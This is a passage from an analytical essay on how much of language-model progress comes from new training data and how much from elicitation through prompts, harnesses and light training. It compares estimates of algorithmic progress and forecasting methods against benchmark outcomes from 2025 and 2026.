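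This is the most direct evidence that data contributed more than recipes, but it comes from very small models. Chinchilla's training took about 60,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. A small model has little capacity to spare, so careful filtering may help it more than it would help a large one. Training a large model would also require repeating a heavily filtered dataset many times. Many improvements to recipes keep training stable at large scale or reduce the compute needed for long contexts, and those benefits cannot appear in small runs.

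The benchmarks also suit filtered web text. The Pile, a dataset with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps on the tests. A programming benchmark might rank the two differently. Most of the datasets were also different selections from the same web crawl, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or new material from experts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for improving the selection of existing data than for adding new data.

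### Byrnes and Ho on the rate of progress

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five kinds:

- improvements to the learning algorithm, which Byrnes puts at perhaps 10 times since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction
- methods that make long contexts practical, which are important but hard to measure
- engineering for particular hardware, which has a ceiling because no chip can do more than 100% of its rated work
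- better data, including expert answers, filtered text and text from stronger models
- changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools

Byrnes tried this division on nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests splitting this reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. The figures for data and algorithms are broadly similar to Patel and Han's, but Byrnes chose them as a plausible split of a known total and did not measure them.

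Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about a fourfold gain each year. Over seven years, that would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible, although some readers replied that Amodei meant only the current rate. Byrnes suspects that some gains are being counted twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and see the share of their capacity it uses fall from 60% to 40%, before its engineers restore it to 60%. Calling that recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain counts it twice if the estimate of compute growth already assumes 60% use of the new chips.

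Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho's estimate differs from Byrnes's partly because Ho's definition includes better data and post-training. At 10 times a year, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a multiplier of about a million, yet, as Ho acknowledges, their designs are not that different. Better data and changes whose effect grows with scale could help explain this, but Ho is not sure that they add up to a million.

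The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute any developer has needed to reach a given score.

| Estimate | What it measures | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten benchmarks, very small models | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 |
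| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on fixed texts | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6 |
| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | Judgement covering all training | 10 |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a given score | 60 |

Much of this range arises because the estimates measure different things. A developer catching up can train on text from a stronger model, which makes a known level of ability far cheaper to reach but does less to extend what the best models can do. Estimates based on benchmarks also include any gain from training for those benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but this is the price of running models, not training them.

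### Elicitation in the same unit

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the multiplier to prompts, tools and light fine-tuning. For each enhancement, they estimated how much more training compute the plain model would have needed to match the enhanced model's score. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's multiplier on those tests was more than 20.

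The table shows some of their estimates for models of that period. The extra training is a share of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | Multiplier | Extra training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on one set of questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on one mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
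| InstructGPT's fine-tuning | Over 3,900 at following instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged |

InstructGPT's fine-tuning did not improve its results on many other language tests, so its figure of 3,900 applies only to a narrow improvement, whereas extra pretraining usually helps with many tasks at once. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and had to make rough comparisons, so they put little weight on any single figure.

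Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the improvement from reasoning is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 10, within a range of 1 to 100. Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning.

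To separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without the newer model's extended thinking. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally, so a multiplier of 10 would split into a factor of roughly 3.2 from each. The split is uncertain because they had to assume that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so longer answers may explain some of the gain credited to training.

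A multiplier measures the size of a gain, not whether training created an ability or drew it out. The "Okay" opening for Olmo-3-7B would have a large multiplier even though the model learned nothing. Some gains, such as getting recent news from a web search, have no meaningful multiplier because no amount of extra training on old text could match them.

### Why the shares do not add up

When improvements overlap, each one's share of the gain depends on the order in which they are counted. In Patel and Han's experiment, changing the dataset first gives data a multiplier of 12 and leaves only about 1.25 for the recipe. Changing the recipe first gives the recipe 3.7 and leaves about 4 for data. On a log scale, data's share of the total gain is 92% in the first order and 52% in the second. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues use Shapley values, which average over the possible orders and would give data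 72% here. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but removing the new data would not necessarily eliminate exactly 72% of the gain.

The effects of algorithmic changes can also overlap with one another. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined multiplier of 7.9 for a set of changes whose separate effects multiply to 21.7.

Other improvements depend on one another. In the experiments of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, reinforcement learning extended a model's skills to a new setting only when pretraining had included enough of that setting. Removing either that data or the reinforcement learning would have removed the gain, so all of it could be credited to either one. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly argues that the problems developers write for reinforcement learning were of little use until someone had a method for learning from them. Harnesses also complicate the division, since the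 gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was much larger in one harness than in the other.

Some gains also fit under more than one heading. Better synthetic text looks like a gain from data, but producing it takes compute to train and run the models that write it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance for 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

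Researchers could measure these dependencies by extending Patel and Han's design to post-training and harnesses. They would take an old and a new version of each of four components: the recipe, the pretraining data, the reinforcement learning and the harness. They would then test all 16 combinations with the same compute budget. The results would show how much each change adds when the other components are old and when they are new. The experiment would need models large enough to benefit from reinforcement learning, which would make it far more expensive than training the small models Patel and Han used.

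## What each view implies for forecasts

A forecaster has to judge which gains will continue, but does not have to work out exactly how much past progress came from added data and how much from elicitation. The two views lead to different expectations, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check several of them.

### Where the predictions differ

| Question | If added data lead | If elicitation leads |
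|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace? | The supply of useful text, expert work and training environments | The discovery of better prompts, harnesses and light training |
| Which tasks improve? | Those with new training material | Any task on which models have unused ability |
| Do released models improve? | Only when they receive new information | Yes, as people learn how to use them |
| What does a low score mean? | The model probably lacks the ability | The test may have drawn out too little |
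| When do gains slow? | When useful data run short | When little unused ability remains |

If added data expands what models can do, a forecaster should watch the supply of training material. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating text could stretch that supply tenfold but not a hundredfold. Even the tenfold figure holds only if results from small models carry over to large ones and overfitting does little harm. A tenfold increase would lower the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size by only 2% to 4%.

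Developers can also generate text, and K2-Horizon's pretraining data already included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The supply of such text depends more on whether models can write material that a model can learn from, and whether anyone can check it, than on the size of the web.

Expert work and training environments are harder to count. An environment consists of tasks, software in which a model can act, and a way to score the result. In Lambert's comparison, reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems beat fine-tuning on millions of worked examples, which suggests that the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much such material helps. The data view also implies that models should improve in fields with good records and automatic checks, such as programming, before they improve in fields like laboratory science.

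If gains come mainly from elicitation, a test result can go out of date without anyone training a new model. But researchers can estimate a limit on the gains from any one model. In Yue and colleagues' training run, the base model solved 10% of new problems on one attempt and 69% within 256 attempts. If further training only made existing solutions more reliable, the single-attempt score could rise towards 69% and would then level off, while the 256-attempt score stayed about the same. A clear rise in the 256-attempt score would suggest a new ability, at least within that number of attempts.

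### A one-off gain mistaken for a trend

Suppose a new harness is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, and nobody finds another improvement like it. Three years later, the gain is still fivefold. A forecaster who treated it as a yearly rate would predict 5 × 5 × 5, or 125-fold, which is 25 times too high.

Mistaking a one-off gain for a recurring one is harder to notice when the gain arrives together with a lasting trend. If other improvements give a threefold gain every year, a one-off fivefold gain brings the first year's total to 15-fold. Extending that rate gives 3,375-fold after three years, but the correct figure is 3 × 3 × 3 × 5, or 135-fold. The opposite mistake, treating a recurring fivefold gain as a one-off, is just as large. It predicts a fivefold gain after three years instead of a 125-fold gain.

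Many elicitation gains fall in between, because they happen once per model but recur with the next one. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for the later GPT-6 Astra. Developers may also train the next model to do what a harness did for the last one. The gain then shows up as progress in the model, and a forecaster who adds it to the harness's original gain counts it twice.

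### Predicting scores from weaker models

Forecasts can account for elicitation by measuring how its effect changes as models improve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, then looked for weighted combinations of scores that captured the differences between models. One combination explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.

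They then fitted an S-shaped curve from these combinations to the score they wanted to predict. To make the result easier to read, they converted each model's ability into the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the fitted curves are

score without reasoning = σ(1.09x − 4.77)

score with chain of thought = σ(2.04x − 5.53),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and x is the base-10 logarithm of the equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ operations.

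| Equivalent compute | Without reasoning | With chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | 7% | 19% | 12 points |
| 10²⁴ operations | 18% | 64% | 46 points |

The same prompting method adds almost four times as many points to the stronger model's score as to the weaker model's. A forecaster who measured the weaker model's gain of 12 points and added it to the stronger model's plain score would predict 30%, less than half the value on the fitted curve. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves only to models with up to 8.4 × 10²² operations of training compute, and found that the curves predicted the scores of stronger models well.

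The method also worked for simple agents. After setting aside the best tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores from those of much weaker models. They tested basic prompts and simple harnesses, and left fine-tuning and heavier use of inference compute for later work. Their method can project the value of a known technique, but not of one that nobody has invented, because there are no results to fit a curve to.

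### Fine-tuning small models to see what is coming

Another problem is that forecasters have no trend to extend when every existing model scores no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They used this pattern to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

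They describe accuracy as

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0),

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. With D fine-tuning examples, they model the point of emergence as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

One forecasting method estimates k, α and C from many fine-tuning runs, then sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed with prompting alone.

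Snell and colleagues fitted this law to saved copies of a three-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. To see how early the method works, they removed the most trained copies. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method could still predict emergence at about four times the training compute of the remaining copies, but on tests of common sense and grammar it managed only about twice. Even a fourfold lead gives little warning, because better methods and data alone would match a fourfold increase in compute in about nine months at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

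Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the small model already has or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused. The forecast can work in either case. The fine-tuning result is also a reason for concern about the small model itself, because anyone with the same examples could give it the ability now.

### Separate forecasts for low and high elicitation

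Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made two forecasts for the same benchmarks. They fitted a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Chatbot Arena is a site where people choose between two models' answers. When they tested the method on 38 earlier models, its typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

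For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models in their own simple harness, with a command line, Python and a file editor. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best published results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and other issues from real software projects.

The table compares their forecasts, made in February 2025, with what happened. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges.

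| | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% | 76.8% in a simple harness, 80.9% at best (February) |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 | By April 2026 |

Both outcomes in the top row are scores for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*), which was still the record in February. The benchmark's own team ran every model in the same simple harness and got 76.8% for Opus 4.5 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The high forecast was therefore 6 points too high and the low one 23 points too low.

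The forecasters had expected a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation, but the actual gap for the leading model was 4. Models had apparently learned to do much of what the elaborate harnesses of 2024 did for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast did not account for models trained to reason at length, and those models beat the low forecast. The benchmark team also used a different harness from the one used for the forecast, so a better simple harness may explain part of the difference.

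Faults in the benchmark also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A model that failed all of these but solved everything else would score about 84%, so a model may have needed luck or memorization to reach 87%.

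Scores still kept rising. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists ten models above 90% in a minimal harness by September, 16 months before the date in the low forecast. Claude Opus 5 has the top score, 97%, which means it failed only 15 problems. Unless the tests had changed, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems. OpenAI found that models from three companies could recite some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so memorization probably contributed. The early 2026 scores are therefore a better check on the forecast than the date when models passed 90%.

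The Cybench results support the same conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in the company's test, in each of ten trials. That was eight months before the high forecast's central date and at the start of its 95% range (April 2026 to April 2029).

### Test scores as lower bounds

The elicitation view implies that a model's test score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives evidence for this. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, the software environments and the token limits, then ran the main models again. Their scores rose significantly, although the models themselves had not changed.

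The other example comes from Anthropic, which uses a set of research tasks to judge whether its models could speed up AI development. In one, the model rewrites a piece of code to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in the standard harness and 427-fold in an experimental one. The newer Claude Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold in the standard harness, so the older model with better software beat it. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and 300-fold with 40 hours. The standard result put Opus 4.6 just short of the eight-hour mark, though it could pass the 40-hour mark in the experimental harness.

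A more elaborate harness does not always give a better estimate. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal harness and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the minimal harness and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The minimal runs cost two to three times as much per problem, so a larger budget may explain their higher scores.

Academic papers also lag behind the best available models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. It used Epoch AI's combined capability scale to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. In the typical paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew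 by about four points a year, so a trend line drawn through published results would rise too slowly.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the scale, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. Authors careful enough to state a date may also use newer models, or many of the other papers' tests may have taken place earlier than assumed, when the frontier was less advanced.

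These figures compare models and exclude any further loss from weak prompts or missing tools. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on, yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would not hold for a current model. A forecaster should still treat a published failure as evidence about one model and one set-up, often an old one.

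### The acceleration since reasoning models

Epoch AI's April 2026 finding that progress had sped up on three of four measures is relevant to both views. To check for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted the next six months. Across the three measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

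Elicitation easily explains the jump, since a new way of using existing ability should raise scores quickly. The steeper line afterwards requires a continuing source of improvement, because progress should have slowed if developers were only drawing out a fixed amount of ability. That source could be more training environments, as the data view suggests, but it could also be increasing compute at inference or a series of base models that each added new ability to draw out.

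The pattern across tasks is equally ambiguous. The data view predicts faster progress in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy, and the three measures on which progress sped up lean towards those fields. But WeirdML, the measure on which progress did not speed up, restricts attempts and tools. Those restrictions limit elicitation, so the elicitation view could also explain the result. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. Developers expanded reinforcement learning, inference compute and written reasoning within the same few months, and Epoch AI's data cannot separate their effects.

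Anthropic found a similar acceleration in its own models' progress. The recent trend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities precisely. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by its human researchers and does not know whether the faster pace will last. It keeps the details of those advances private, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they are a one-off or the start of a new trend.

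### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported. The 1946 conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The training text cannot have contained the disproof, because nobody had found one. This rules out a crude version of the data view, in which models can only repeat solutions they have read.

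The disproof does not rule out the more careful version. Mathematicians have written a great deal about their methods, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can add practice in using them. A model trained this way could combine methods in a way that is absent from the data, as Arora and Goyal's theory predicts. The disproof also fits the elicitation view, since earlier models may have learned the same methods and lacked only the time or the right harness to combine them.

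Researchers could test these explanations by giving an older model many attempts with the same harness and token budget as the new model. A single success by the new model is not enough to distinguish the explanations, because one disproof could come from a model that succeeds every time or from one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

Both views also predict rapid gains in mathematics, because it has plentiful text, its answers can be checked automatically, and it benefits from long reasoning. A field with little written material and no quick way to check answers would be a better test. Rapid progress there without new data would support the elicitation view, while progress that began only after developers collected expert examples would support the data view.

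### What a forecast has to state

A useful forecast specifies the kind of model and the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 100% in another, so whether a prediction that "AI will reach 90%" had come true would have depended on the harness. A forecast about the best available harness should also specify whether that includes harnesses that nobody has built yet.

A forecast also needs a budget that sets the number of attempts, the tokens or money for each problem, and whether the model is told if an answer was right. For example, someone can check a forecast of "at least 90% on the first attempt, in a command-line harness, with at most two million tokens per problem." To learn why a forecast failed, researchers can keep running an old model in new harnesses and new models in an old harness, with the same budget throughout. The old model's gains come from elicitation,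 while the new models' gains come from changes in training. Researchers still need to sample the old model many times to tell whether those changes added abilities or drew out existing ones.

A forecaster has to say whether each gain is expected to recur every year, recur with each new model, or happen only once. A forecaster who can't tell should publish a separate figure for each possibility, because an average wouldn't describe any of them.
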